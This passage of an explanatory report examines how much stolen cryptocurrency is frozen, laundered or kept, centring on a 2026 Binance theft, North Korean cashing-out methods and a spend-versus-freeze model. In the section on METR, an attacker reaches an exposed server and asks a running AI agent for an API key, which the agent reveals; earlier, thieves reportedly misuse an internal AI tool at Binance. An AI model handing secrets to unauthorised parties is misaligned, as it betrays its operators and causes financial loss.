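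| Cashed out | The thief has exchanged it for ordinary money or goods | Yes, or already has | No |

These categories overlap. Suppose a thief takes $100 million. Issuers freeze $40 million and later return $10 million of that to the victim. The thief puts $25 million through a mixer and sells $5 million of the mixed coins for cash. The thief has kept $60 million, $55 million of it still in cryptocurrency. Headlines that companies stopped $40 million or that the thief laundered $25 million would both be true, but neither figure shows how much the thief kept.

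These figures don't change when an exchange replaces its customers' coins. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and Binance set aside more than $6.34 billion of company funds to cover the loss. Two days after the theft, Binance (2026) announced that it had covered 90% of the loss, using its corporate treasury, an emergency fund for users and part of a fund that protects futures traders. It finished covering the loss on 12 November and lifted the last restrictions on withdrawals two weeks later.

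Customers lost access to some of their coins for four weeks, but Binance reimbursed them in full. The reimbursement moved the loss from the customers to Binance and took nothing back from the thieves. Binance's emergency fund was still at half of its $1 billion target in early December, according to Coin Insider's *Binance Co-CEO Apologizes for $6.3 Billion Hack*.

### Twenty minutes at Binance

The Binance theft is the best case for comparing assets because the thieves took both coins that a company could freeze and coins that nobody could freeze, all in one evening. US authorities blame a North Korean hacking unit called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies involvement.

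The thieves spent months breaking into Binance's systems. According to Binance, they used fake job interviews and compromised an engineer's computer, then used one of the company's internal AI tools to gain control of wallets belonging to two other engineers. Like most exchanges, Binance keeps some coins offline and the rest in "hot" wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that it can pay withdrawals quickly. A signing system checks each withdrawal against the company's rules and signs it with the wallet's private key. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, concluded that the thieves got this system to sign their withdrawals, so they did not need to copy the keys.

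Crypto Valley Journal's timeline of the theft begins at 8:05 p.m. UTC, when the thieves started emptying Binance's wallets on the XRP Ledger, the network that carries the coin XRP. They started on its Solana wallets shortly after 8:10. At 8:20 they took 18,270 bitcoin, and over two minutes they took 612.7 million USDT from a wallet on the Tron network.

The theft on Ethereum took more preparation. Since 2025 the owner of an Ethereum address has been able to sign an authorisation that lets a program control the address. The thieves had written a program of about 130 lines for this and rehearsed with it that afternoon. An authorisation works only if it contains the address's current transaction count, and Binance's wallet was sending withdrawals so quickly that the count kept changing. The thieves submitted 50 authorisations with consecutive counts, and one matched. At 8:24 they took 167,464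 ether and 63 other kinds of token in a single transaction, worth about $2.5 billion in total.

Most of the money left the wallet in about 20 minutes. Because the program controlled the wallet until Binance revoked the authorisation at 12:10 a.m., the thieves also took new deposits at least four times.

Estimates of the total differ by almost 9%. Chainalysis, another tracing company, put it at $5.91 billion, according to The National. Binance put it at about $6.3 billion, TRM Labs at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, and Elliptic at $6.43 billion across eleven. The firms counted different blockchains and may have used different prices, since cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after the news broke.

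### What the issuers could freeze

The table shows roughly what the thieves took. The stablecoin figures come from an Abu Dhabi court file cited in the German-language report *Stablecoins* (2026). The other figures are TRM's valuations at the time of the theft, or calculations from those valuations and that evening's ether price.

| Asset | Value taken | Who could freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| USDT | $2.50 billion | Tether |
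| Bitcoin | $1.47 billion | Nobody |
| USDC | $0.83 billion | Circle |
| Ether | about $0.46 billion | Nobody, except a little on Arbitrum |
| XRP | $0.30 billion | Nobody |
| Other stablecoins | $0.13 billion | Their issuers |
| Solana's coin | $0.10 billion | Nobody |
| Everything else | about $0.6 billion | Varies |
| Total | $6.36 billion | |

Stablecoins made up about 54% of the theft. The thieves evidently knew that issuers would try to block the coins, because they began selling them at once and overpaid for ether. They swapped 434 million USDT for 160,451 ether, paying 12 to 26% more than the market price. The ether was worth about $372 million at that evening's price, so selling in a hurry cost them around $60 million.

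They also used Aave, the lending program that the KelpDAO thieves had used in April. They deposited 59.9 million USDT as security and borrowed ether worth about $44 million, presumably with no intention of repaying it. That left the USDT in Aave's shared pool and the ether with them. On Tron, they exchanged another 234 million USDT for TRX, the network's native coin.

The thieves had turned roughly $786 million of stablecoins into coins that no issuer could block by the time the first freezes came, about an hour after the theft began. Official accounts describe a faster response. Tether gives a figure of 30 minutes, and a US Secret Service official said that investigators had frozen funds "within minutes of the hack". Both may be counting from when Binance raised the alarm.

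TRM estimated that issuers froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*. That is roughly three-quarters of the stablecoins the thieves took. Nobody froze any of the bitcoin. The only ether known to have been taken back was the 8,426 that Arbitrum's council moved, worth about $20 million. Because the thieves and the victim were the same, most of the difference in how much they kept must come from the kind of asset.

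Estimates of the total frozen range from about $2.7 billion to over $2.9 billion. TRM's total, including Arbitrum's coins, is about $2.7 billion. Binance's is $2.85 billion "frozen or intercepted", which may include money that other exchanges caught. The US Department of Justice gave the highest figure, claiming on 23 November that it had helped in the "freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of over $2.9 billion, which combines money that is only frozen with money that has been returned.

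Subtracting these figures from the estimated amount stolen leaves the thieves with 54 to 58%, or about $3.5 billion at the prices on the day. This is an upper limit on what they can use, because it assumes they can eventually sell everything that hasn't been frozen.

### What the thieves have done with the rest

On 6 November, eight days after the theft, Elliptic reported that the thieves had used more than 20,000 wallets on 16 blockchains and made 65,000 transactions. They had converted about $124 million of other coins into bitcoin. But according to The Block, Elliptic thought the thieves had probably cashed out only a "negligible amount".

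Some people suspected that AI agents were running the operation because the transfers were so fast. Chainalysis had reported laundering patterns it had not seen before, with thousands of transactions in a short period. On Tron, many addresses first received exactly 1 TRX and then the sum to be passed on, and one wallet made 546 transfers at a typical interval of 96 seconds. A simple script can make transfers like these. Elliptic at first said that it could not judge whether AI agents were involved. By 6 November it was more definite, saying that "nothing we have seen shows an AI agent making decisions". An agent could still have been involved, since a blockchain doesn't record how a program chose its transactions, but so far nobody has published evidence of one.

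The thieves did not move most of the ether for more than two weeks. On 17 November they moved 74,880 ether, worth about $137 million, in three hours. CoinGape's *Binance Hacker Launders $136.8M in ETH via THORChain* reports that they swapped all of it for bitcoin on THORChain, the swap network that the Bybit thieves had also used. Three days later, however, Elliptic found that the thieves had moved about 488,000 ether from five wallets but had put only about $70 million of it through THORChain, leaving most of the rest at new addresses.

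The thieves then used coinjoins to mix the bitcoin they had bought. Coinjoins are transactions that combine several people's bitcoin so that observers can't easily match senders with recipients. The Block's *Binance hack laundering ramps up as $149 million in bitcoin mixed* (2026) reports that about 90% of the mixing up to 20 November had happened since that Tuesday. The bitcoin stolen directly from Binance still had not moved. Elliptic again thought that the thieves had turned very little into cash.

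By 26 November the totals were much larger. Howcroft's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* gives estimates of more than $600 million through THORChain and $342 million through coinjoins. CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain* adds these to get $942 million, but says this isn't a total of separate coins. Elliptic says that some money may have passed through THORChain more than once. The thieves had also been mixing bitcoin within hours of buying it on THORChain, and a thief who swaps $10 million of ether and then mixes the resulting bitcoin adds $10 million to both figures.

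The coinjoin total rose by $193 million between 20 and 26 November, a rough pace of $32 million a day. At that rate, the thieves would need more than two months to mix what Elliptic thought they still held. The tracing firms therefore had reason to tell Howcroft that the launderers were moving closer to cashing out, but the launderers would still have to find buyers for the mixed bitcoin.

Elliptic's estimate of what the thieves held fell from $3.21 billion just after the theft to $3.11 billion on 6 November and $2.35 billion on 20 November. Most of this $860 million decline came from falling prices rather than anything the thieves did, and none of the value lost that way went to Binance. Over those three weeks, bitcoin fell by about a fifth and ether by about a quarter, judging by the values that various reports give for the stolen coins. Price falls of that size would reduce the original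 $3.21 billion to about $2.5 billion.

### Two courts and the same frozen tokens

On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi Global Market, the financial centre where Binance is mainly regulated, granted a worldwide freezing order against the unknown hackers. The order can cover up to $6.5 billion, but this limit doesn't indicate how much money anyone has found. Binance's lawyers served the order through the blockchain on about 26,000 addresses. The order gave the hackers until 30 November to list, under oath, their assets worth more than $50,000.

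The useful part of the order bars 18 companies, which the court did not accuse of wrongdoing, from unblocking, destroying or reissuing the frozen tokens without the court's permission. They include Circle and USD1's issuer, BitGo. Tether isn't among the 18, although it froze more than half of the total. Coin Insider's *Abu Dhabi Court Grants Binance $6.5 Billion Worldwide Freezing Order* reports that Binance was dealing with Tether directly.

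The United States had started its own proceedings. On 12 November the Justice Department announced court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, and on 23 November it filed its forfeiture claim to the USDC. The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026) adds up the balances in the complaint. Circle has agreed to issue replacement tokens to the government if the court orders forfeiture.

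The American claim seems to contradict the Abu Dhabi file, which lists only $826 million in USDC. Comparing the two sets of documents largely explains the difference. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* found the same $824.72 million, at four Ethereum addresses, in both. That is almost exactly what the thieves took from Binance as USDC. The American claim also includes about $345 million at other addresses.

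The extra USDC was probably a different asset when the thieves stole it. Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack* reports that the complaint covers 36 addresses on 18 blockchains, though the thieves had stolen from at most eleven. The Justice Department also describes the USDC as both "proceeds and laundered funds". So the Abu Dhabi figure appears to include only the USDC that left Binance, while the American figure also includes USDC the thieves acquired later. Some of that later USDC may have been USDT originally, because about $200 million of the stolen USDT is missing from both the known swaps and Tether's freeze.

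The freeze figures support the larger number. Mint attributes $2.7 billion of freezes to Tether and Circle together. Tether's part was about $1.57 billion, which leaves about $1.1 billion for Circle. If this is right, Circle froze several hundred million dollars that the thieves had swapped into a token it could block.

The two courts are unlikely to give Circle contradictory orders that it has to obey. Under the Abu Dhabi order, American orders prevail if the two conflict, and a company that obeys a valid American order does not breach the Abu Dhabi one. Binance may therefore have to wait for the American forfeiture before it gets most of the USDC. The Justice Department describes its claim as part of an effort to help Binance recover the money, so a dispute over ownership is less likely than in the Bitfinex case, but a judge still has to order the forfeiture.

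The Abu Dhabi court scheduled a hearing for 1 December on whether to continue its order and whether to make the companies hand over frozen tokens. At 9:24 p.m. UTC that day, someone with administrative control of USD1 moved 27,824,039.94 tokens from a hacker's address to one belonging to Binance. Coin Insider's *$27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack* notes that the blockchain doesn't show whether the court authorised this at the hearing. The November order already allowed some transfers that Binance's lawyers had agreed to in writing. According to Jeong, Binance confirmed the next day that it had received the money from BitGo.

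This first return was worth about 0.4% of the theft. It came from the $2.85 billion that companies had already frozen, so that total includes it. Even if Binance eventually recovers everything frozen, it will have lost about $3.5 billion.

### How other large thefts compare

In other large thefts, the thieves kept anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything. The table gives values at the time of each theft, and the last column shows the most the thieves could have kept.

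| Theft | Taken | Frozen, seized or returned | What happened to the rest | Kept share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LuBian, 2020 | $3.5 billion | Nearly all, now in US custody | – | Close to 0% |
| Poly Network, 2021 | about $610 million | Nearly all, returned by the thief | – | Close to 0% |
| Ronin, 2022 | over $600 million | Over $30 million | Mostly laundered | About 95% |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.46 billion | About 4% by April 2025 | Over $1 billion laundered | About 96% |
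| Bitget, September 2026 | $387.5 million | Unclear | About 98% of the bitcoin laundered | Unclear |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 to $6.43 billion | $2.7 to $2.9 billion | Mostly still held | 54–58% |

The Poly Network thief took about $610 million from a service that moves tokens between blockchains, and returned nearly all of it within about two weeks. The thief claimed to have stolen it for fun. Fear may have contributed to the return, because a security company had said it had found clues to the thief's identity, and $610 million of well-known stolen coins would have been hard to sell. Tether had also frozen about $33 million of the stolen money on the first day.

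LuBian was a Chinese bitcoin mining company. Its software generated private keys so badly that someone could guess them by trying one possibility after another. The company sent messages through the blockchain to the addresses where the coins had gone, offering a reward for their return, but according to CryptoRank it got no reply. The coins were worth $3.5 billion when they disappeared and $14.5 billion by the summer of 2025.

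Tracing firms have identified the coins taken from LuBian in 2020 as the roughly 127,000 bitcoin that the United States has claimed in the Chen Zhi case. Nobody has publicly established who took them, but whoever did seems to have spent almost none of the money in nearly five years. The table counts the share kept as low, although LuBian has not recovered anything.

The Ronin and Bybit thefts are at the other end of the range. The Ronin thieves broke into a network that supports an online game, and nobody noticed for six days, which gave them time to exchange the stolen stablecoins for ether. Bloomberg's *Binance Recovers Stolen, Disguised Crypto Loot From Mega Hack* describes the first recovery, about a month after the theft. Binance found $5.8 million in 86 accounts on its own exchange, even though the money had gone through Tornado Cash. Later seizures brought the total recovered to more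 than $30 million.

Bybit noticed its loss almost immediately, but this helped much less than it might have because most of the money was already in ether. Chief executive Ben Zhou said in April 2025 that about 4% of the money was frozen and that investigators had lost track of about 28%. They could still trace the other 68%, but tracing money on a blockchain does not stop anyone from spending it. COIN360 cites estimates that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion.

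The thieves who robbed the exchange Bitget on 24 September 2026 waited until November and then mixed 2,267 bitcoin in 11 days. They had fewer than 35 left. At the time, the bitcoin stolen from Binance had not moved. The Binance thieves have about eight times as much to mix, which would take about three months at the same pace, so the size of the theft may partly explain the delay. They may also be waiting for people to stop watching.

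### What separates high recovery from low recovery

A fast response matters much more when thieves hold stablecoins, which an issuer can block, than when they hold native coins. If the Binance thieves had taken only bitcoin and ether, responding in five minutes would have achieved little more than responding in five days. But they also took stablecoins, and an issuer that had blocked their addresses half an hour earlier might have stopped much of the $786 million they exchanged.

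A thief who has left clues and lives in a country with working police has a reason to return the money or leave it untouched. North Korean hackers, by contrast, have little reason to fear arrest and work for a government that wants the money. The thieves have not voluntarily returned the money in any of the large thefts that investigators attribute to North Korea.

The share of thefts in which the money is returned is a poor guide to the share of stolen money that is returned. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes only 12% of one year's incidents to North Korea but about 60% of the value stolen, $2.06 billion. Hackers who break into a small trading program and return the money for a reward may be quite common, while a few thefts by people who will never negotiate account for most of the losses.

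A thief who keeps native coins for years is safe from issuers but risks someone finding the keys, as happened after the Bitfinex theft. Selling the coins quickly avoids that risk but creates more transactions for investigators to follow. This is probably why the share a thief keeps in the long term is hard to predict from the first month. The Bitfinex thief's share appeared to be nearly 100% at four weeks and stayed there for more than five years before falling by four-fifths in a day.

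Stolen coins that appear recoverable can also become unrecoverable. Coin Insider reports that the wallets investigators had labelled later held only $1.7 million of the KelpDAO money that Arbitrum's council did not reach.

### Yearly recovery rates

PeckShield, a blockchain security company, publishes yearly totals for hacks and scams along with the amount recovered. The rates below are simple divisions.

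| Year | Lost to hacks and scams | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.61 billion | $675 million | 26% |
| 2024 | $3.01 billion | $489 million | 16% |
| 2025 | $4.04 billion | $335 million | 8% |

Losses rose each year and recoveries fell. A few cases can produce most of such a trend, so it does not necessarily mean that thieves are getting better at keeping what they take. In 2023 a hacker returned almost all of the roughly $197 million taken from Euler, a lending program, which made up more than a quarter of that year's recoveries. In 2025 the Bybit theft added about $1.5 billion to the losses and very little to the recoveries. Without Bybit, the 2025 recovery rate would have been about 13%, still lower than the year before, but not dramatically.

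The recovery rate for 2026 will depend almost entirely on whether analysts count the assets frozen after the Binance theft as recovered. Before that theft, estimates of the year's hacking losses ranged from $2.35 billion to $2.68 billion, and the theft raised the total to nearly $9 billion. If analysts count the $2.85 billion of frozen assets, Binance alone will give 2026 a rate of over 30%, the highest of the four years. If they count only the $27.8 million that Binance had received by early December, it will add about 0.3 percentage points. An analyst could honestly use either method, but the two would support opposite conclusions about whether thieves were winning.

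The number of thefts can also rise while the amount stolen falls. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* counts 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, but only $972 million stolen, down from $2.3 billion. A yearly rate by value is therefore of little use to an ordinary victim in judging their own chances of recovering money.

### Who produces the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies with something to gain from them. Tracing firms sell their services to governments and exchanges, including exchanges that thieves have robbed. Fortune (2022) reports that Binance used software from both Chainalysis and Elliptic. ICIJ reports that Binance also cited data from Chainalysis and TRM to claim that it had less exposure to criminal money than six big competitors. A TRM executive responded that comparisons with other exchanges "were not part of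 our analysis".

This gives less reason to doubt some figures than others. The transfers out of Binance's wallets are public, and the three tracing firms' estimates are fairly close. Issuers benefit from making their response sound quick and large, but they can't easily fake a frozen balance on a public ledger.

Estimates of how much thieves have cashed out are much less certain, because the last step usually happens outside the blockchain. Suppose a broker in China takes $5 million of mixed bitcoin and gives a North Korean agent yuan for it. The ledger records only a transfer between two addresses, which looks the same whether the second address belongs to the broker or to the thieves. If a thief instead handed over a device with the keys on it, the ledger would record nothing. Elliptic's finding that very little of the Binance money had been cashed out is plausible, since most of the coins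 were in wallets the firm could see. That finding becomes harder to support as more of the coins pass through coinjoins.

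## Spending stolen funds before they can be recovered

While a thief still holds stolen coins, somebody may freeze them or find the keys. Once the thief spends them, the seller has them and, if honest, can often keep them. The victim can then try to claim whatever the thief bought, but some purchases leave nothing to claim.

### What a victim can take back after a purchase

| What the thief bought | What the victim may recover | The main difficulty |
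|---|---|---|
| A house, car or ship on an official register | The property, or the money from selling it | The register may name a relative or a company |
| Gold, electronics and other movable goods | The goods, if someone finds them | The thief can hide or resell them |
| Cash | The notes, if the police find them | It is hard to link notes to a particular theft |
| Labour | Nothing for work already done | The workers have earned their wages |
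| Computing time | Nothing for hours already used | Nobody can give the hours back |
| Information | Perhaps one copy of it | The thief may have other copies, and can remember it |

Registered property is the easiest to recover because the thief's ownership depends on a record that an official can change. If a thief buys a £500,000 house with stolen money, a court can order the land registry to replace the thief's name with the victim's. By then the house may be worth more or less than the victim lost.

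Cash is harder to trace, as investigators found at the Manila casinos, but the police can still take it from whoever has it. *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026), from the North Korea analysis website 38 North, describes a Russian living in Argentina who exchanged cryptocurrency on behalf of North Korean hackers and other criminals. The authorities seized $15 million in cash from him but only about $121,000 in cryptocurrency. Because he served several kinds of criminals, a victim of one hack would struggle to prove that any of the cash came from that hack.

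Some purchases can be recovered only until the thief uses them. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a paper from the London think tank RUSI, lists a case from 2018–19 in which launderers turned nearly $1.4 million of bitcoin into Apple iTunes gift cards. Apple could have cancelled an unredeemed card, but cancelling it after it was redeemed would have recovered nothing. The same is true of prepaid services. If a thief pays £90,000 for 90 days of computing and the victim finds the seller after 30 days, the seller may be able to cancel the remaining 60 days and return £60,000, but the other £30,000 has paid for computing already used.

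### A race between spending and freezing

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much stolen money a thief can spend before the authorities freeze it. Suppose the thief spends the money at a constant daily rate *s*, and the authorities find and freeze it at a constant daily rate *f*, so that a dollar the thief still has is as likely to be spent or frozen in the next hour as it was in the hour before. On average, the thief would take 1/*s* days to spend a dollar if nobody interfered, and the authorities would take 1/*f* days to freeze it if the thief did nothing.

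Sooner or later each dollar is either spent or frozen. The chance that the thief spends it first is the spending rate divided by the two rates together:

*s* / (*s* + *f*)

If the thief takes three days on average to spend a dollar and the authorities take one day to freeze it, then *s* is 1/3 per day and *f* is 1 per day. The expected share spent is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25%. If the thief takes one day and the authorities take three, the share is 75%. The share depends only on the ratio of the two times, so faster freezing doesn't reduce it if thieves speed up by the same factor.

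The Binance theft included a similar race, although the thieves were swapping stablecoins for other coins rather than buying goods. They swapped about 23% of the stablecoins before the issuers froze nearly all the rest, roughly an hour after the theft began. In the model, the average time to swap a dollar would then be a little over three hours. One theft can't show whether the model is right, but the numbers are at least plausible.

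Assuming a constant freezing rate probably overstates how much money the authorities can freeze in time. It implies that some freezes happen within minutes even when the average is three days, whereas a real victim first has to notice the theft. If one freeze caught all the remaining money exactly three days after the theft, a thief who took a day on average to spend each dollar would already have spent 95% of the stolen money, rather than the 75% implied by a constant rate.

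The model also leaves out the attention that large purchases attract. A thief who buys a $10 million house has to deal with lawyers and a bank, and any of them may ask where the money came from. If spending twice as fast also makes the authorities freeze the money twice as fast, the thief gains nothing by hurrying.

Sellers may also take *d* days to deliver. If the victim can stop the delivery and get the money back during that time, the thief has to avoid a freeze until the goods arrive, which multiplies the share by *e*<sup>−*fd*</sup>. A two-day wait would cut the 25% in the first example to about 3%, and the 75% in the second to about 39%. A delay therefore helps the victim much more when somebody is likely to raise the alarm during it.

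The authorities win the race when they block the money, even if they take custody of it much later. Reddy reports in *US moves to disrupt North Korean crypto theft* (2026) that a US court approved the seizure of part of the Binance money two weeks after the theft. The thieves could not spend the coins that issuers had already blocked by then. With bitcoin and ether, *f* is close to zero, and the model predicts that the thief will eventually spend almost everything. The thief can then spend the coins only as quickly as they can find people willing to take them.

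### The theft of METR's computing credits

A thief who steals a service directly doesn't have to find a seller. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, disclosed on 31 August that an outside attacker had used about $600,000 worth of its computing credits over three weeks. The attacker had stolen an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a company's service at the key owner's expense.

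In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, on a personal rented server. A Google login was supposed to protect the server. But the researcher had used AI to write the app that ran on it, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then asked one of the agents for the key, and the agent revealed it.

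METR was slow to notice because its own tests use a lot of computing and often produce odd error messages. The AI models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

When METR realised what was happening, it replaced the key and told the developer. This stopped further use, but nobody could recover the three weeks of computing that the developer's machines had already done, and the attacker could keep whatever text or code the models had produced. The attacker used an average of about $29,000 worth of computing a day, so if METR had noticed after two days, the theft might have come to less than $60,000.

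Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 is the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss. The developer probably spent less on running the computers than it charges customers. METR did not report what the attacker used the models for, and someone who resold the access cheaply would have made much less.

### What North Korea buys with stolen coins

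*The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), is the most detailed official account of how North Korea spends stolen cryptocurrency. Eleven countries formed the team after Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations expert panel in 2024. The report estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The team's next report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), does not update the account of spending.

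The hackers usually need ordinary money before they can buy much. MSMT describes a typical nine-step process. The hackers swap what they stole for coins that are hard to freeze, sometimes put them through a mixer, and store them mainly as bitcoin. Later they may mix the bitcoin again, then move the money to the Tron network and convert it to USDT. They send the USDT to a broker, usually in China, who keeps a share and pays them the rest in ordinary money. The payment often goes into a Chinese bank account that North Koreans control under someone else's name. Because Tether can freeze USDT, the hackers risk a freeze again when they convert to it, but only near the end of the process.

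Brokers can also give the hackers' side goods as well as or instead of cash, in what 38 North calls "goods-based settlements". In a US case that 38 North also describes, prosecutors allege that Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of a North Korean bank, and three cryptocurrency traders laundered money from hacked exchanges and used it to pay Hong Kong front companies for goods for North Korea. Some proceeds from thefts since 2017 went to a bitcoin address that the group used for these payments. This is the clearest published link between stolen coins and particular purchases, although 38 North does not say what the goods were.

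North Korean officials have also tried to trade directly in USDT. MSMT gives five examples:

- In 2024 a company tried to pay for Russian fuel.
- In 2024 a purchasing agent tried to sell several tons of gold for about $300 million.
- In late 2024 weapons officials had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million.
- In January 2025 an official sold military communications equipment to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in USDT.
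- In 2025 the agent who had tried to sell the gold planned to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million.

These examples are weaker evidence of spending than they first appear. In three of the five, North Korea was the seller and would have received USDT. The other two were purchases, but the report does not say that either went through or that the USDT was stolen. They do suggest that some suppliers of restricted goods accept stablecoins, which would let a thief skip the broker.

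Some of the money pays for further hacking. MSMT found that the North Korean group Andariel uses ransomware, software that locks victims' computers until they pay, to cover its expenses, including rented servers. Even if investigators later traced a ransom to the server company, the group would already have used the servers.

The MSMT governments say the proceeds fund North Korea's priorities, including its weapons programmes. In January 2026 a US official told a United Nations meeting that the money pays for purchases abroad and for weapons programmes, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026). In The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*, the security researcher Michael Barnhart ties progress in North Korea's drone programme directly to the thefts and to the earnings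 of its IT workers abroad. Such a link is likely but hard to prove for any particular weapon, because stolen money spent on food frees other money for missiles.

### How long cashing out takes and what it costs

Laundering coins is much faster than turning them into ordinary money. After the Bybit theft in February 2025, the thieves laundered 499,000 ether in ten days but took several months to cash out, according to Elliptic figures in the Ukrainian-language Voice of America report *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. MSMT says the thieves had probably cashed out all of the money by September 2025, but outsiders cannot easily check this because MSMT attributes it to information from one of its member governments.

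The small size of each sale helps explain the delay. An exchange employee told Owen and També that North Koreas sell stablecoins to individuals about $7,000 at a time. ZeroShadow, a company that investigated the Bybit theft, found launderers splitting money into amounts as small as $30,000 to limit the loss from any single freeze. Selling $1.46 billion would take almost 49,000 sales of $30,000, or more than 200,000 sales of $7,000, which gives investigators more time.

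North Korea does not always launder stolen coins quickly. In 2022 a tracing company found that it had yet to launder $170 million worth, some dating back to 2017, according to 38 North.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for the brokers' discount. Neither MSMT nor Owen and També give a percentage, though both say that brokers take a share or buy at a discount. RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that North Korea received only a third of the coins' value in some transactions. That estimate is more than four years old and was not an average. A researcher quoted in CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* gave 15% as an illustration of what freezes, fees and brokers together might take.

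The Bybit thieves would have ended up with about $490 million if they had received a third of what they stole, and about $1.24 billion if they had lost only 15%. A thief can therefore avoid almost every freeze and still lose most of the value.

Even a steep discount may not deter a government with few other sources of foreign money. The coins stolen from Binance were worth about a sixth of North Korea's estimated annual economic output, according to Howcroft. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told her that laundering them could take months or years, but that cashing out even a fraction would make the theft worthwhile.

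### Who bears the loss

The discount partly compensates brokers for the risk of a freeze. In July 2024 Tether froze USDT in a wallet belonging to Huione Pay, the Cambodian conglomerate's payments business. According to Elliptic's analysis in Owen and També, the wallet had received about $35 million from a hack that investigators attribute to North Korea. If Huione Pay had already paid the hackers for the coins, the company bore the loss from the freeze instead of the hackers.

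When a thief uses a stolen key to buy computing, the key's owner may get the bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. In February 2026 someone used its key to run up a bill of about $82,314 in roughly two days. The company asked Google for relief but had received none by early March. METR avoided a bill only because its credits were free.

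Whoever bears the loss has the strongest reason to prevent the next one. An online shop that has to cover chargebacks will check a suspicious card order before it ships a laptop. A computing company that can charge the customer for a thief's usage has less reason to stop it, though it may never collect the money and could lose the customer. A seller who can keep stolen money as long as they suspected nothing may even prefer not to ask questions. The law limits this by requiring some businesses to check their customers and by not protecting buyers and sellers who ignore obvious warning signs.

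### Identity checks and delivery delays

Most of the published evidence about sellers' reactions comes from cryptocurrency exchanges. Owen and També drew on 25 interviews, mainly with exchanges, banks and investigators. One exchange employee said that when the company holds a suspicious payment and asks where the money came from, launderers linked to North Korea may send 50 to 70 messages demanding a refund. The launderers claim that the money was an inheritance or a gift from a friend, and that they have no receipts because they met the friend in person.

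Launderers get past identity checks by paying other people to open accounts or hand over their details. In one case, an exchange received a complaint in Korean about an account in the name of an Indonesian woman. Some exchanges ask customers to copy gestures on camera. This stops a launderer who has only bought a stranger's documents and can't fake a convincing video. A launderer can instead pay an account holder who stays available for such checks, but this costs more and leaves more evidence for the police, so the checks make laundering harder even when they don't stop it.

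Exchanges also have a commercial reason to release frozen money. Launderers complain publicly about the freeze, and other customers can't tell that the complaint comes from a thief. According to the same exchange employee, launderers prefer services that tend to side with the customer.

Governments can make that choice less attractive. In November 2026 the US Treasury barred American financial institutions from processing transfers to a Seychelles-based exchange. *US blacklists Seychelles-based crypto exchange over North Korean laundering* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the Treasury linked the exchange to at least $16.7 billion in transactions connected to illegal activity. Erskine's *Compliance Harmony* argues for closer supervision of luxury dealers, estate agents and casinos that offer cryptocurrency services. Such rules would move some of the checking to the businesses where thieves spend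 the money, but would do little about suppliers who already sell missiles or fuel in breach of sanctions.

Delays can make stolen funds harder to spend even when nobody checks identities. In March 2024 a developer, probably a North Korean working under a false identity, stole about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from Munchables, a game on a network called Blast. MSMT explains that outside services for moving coins off Blast accepted at most 3 ether per transfer, so emptying the wallet would have taken about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own service had no limit but made users wait 14 days. The thieves cashed out only $6,220, and they returned the stolen ether the next day after talks with the network's creator. MSMT thinks the difficulty of moving the money probably contributed to their decision, although it also judges that they were better at programming than at laundering. Honest users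 of Blast faced the same limits and wait.

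## Freezing the assets of a state

Governments can also freeze money that nobody has stolen. Within four days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked about $300 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. That was nearly 50 times what thieves took from Binance in 2026. Most of the Russian money was still blocked in late 2026, and the governments had not agreed on what to do with it.

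### Four days in February 2022

A central bank keeps foreign reserves so that the country can pay for imports and debts in a crisis, or buy its own currency when its price is falling. Apart from gold, reserves are mostly deposits and government bonds, which are entries in other countries' ledgers. According to Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia*, the Bank of Russia later said that it could not have avoided the risk of a freeze, because currency in electronic form always sits in accounts at foreign banks "and therefore can be frozen". It added that keeping reserves inside the country would be like having none.

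On Saturday 26 February, the leaders of the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission promised to stop Russia using its reserves to soften the effect of sanctions, but gave no date beyond "the coming days" (European Commission, *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures*, 2022). Japan joined on Sunday, according to US Trade Monitor's *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia's Central Bank* (2022). The American, European and Canadian bans had taken effect by Monday. The announcement gave the Bank of Russia two days' warning, but the markets where it could have sold its bonds were closed for the weekend.

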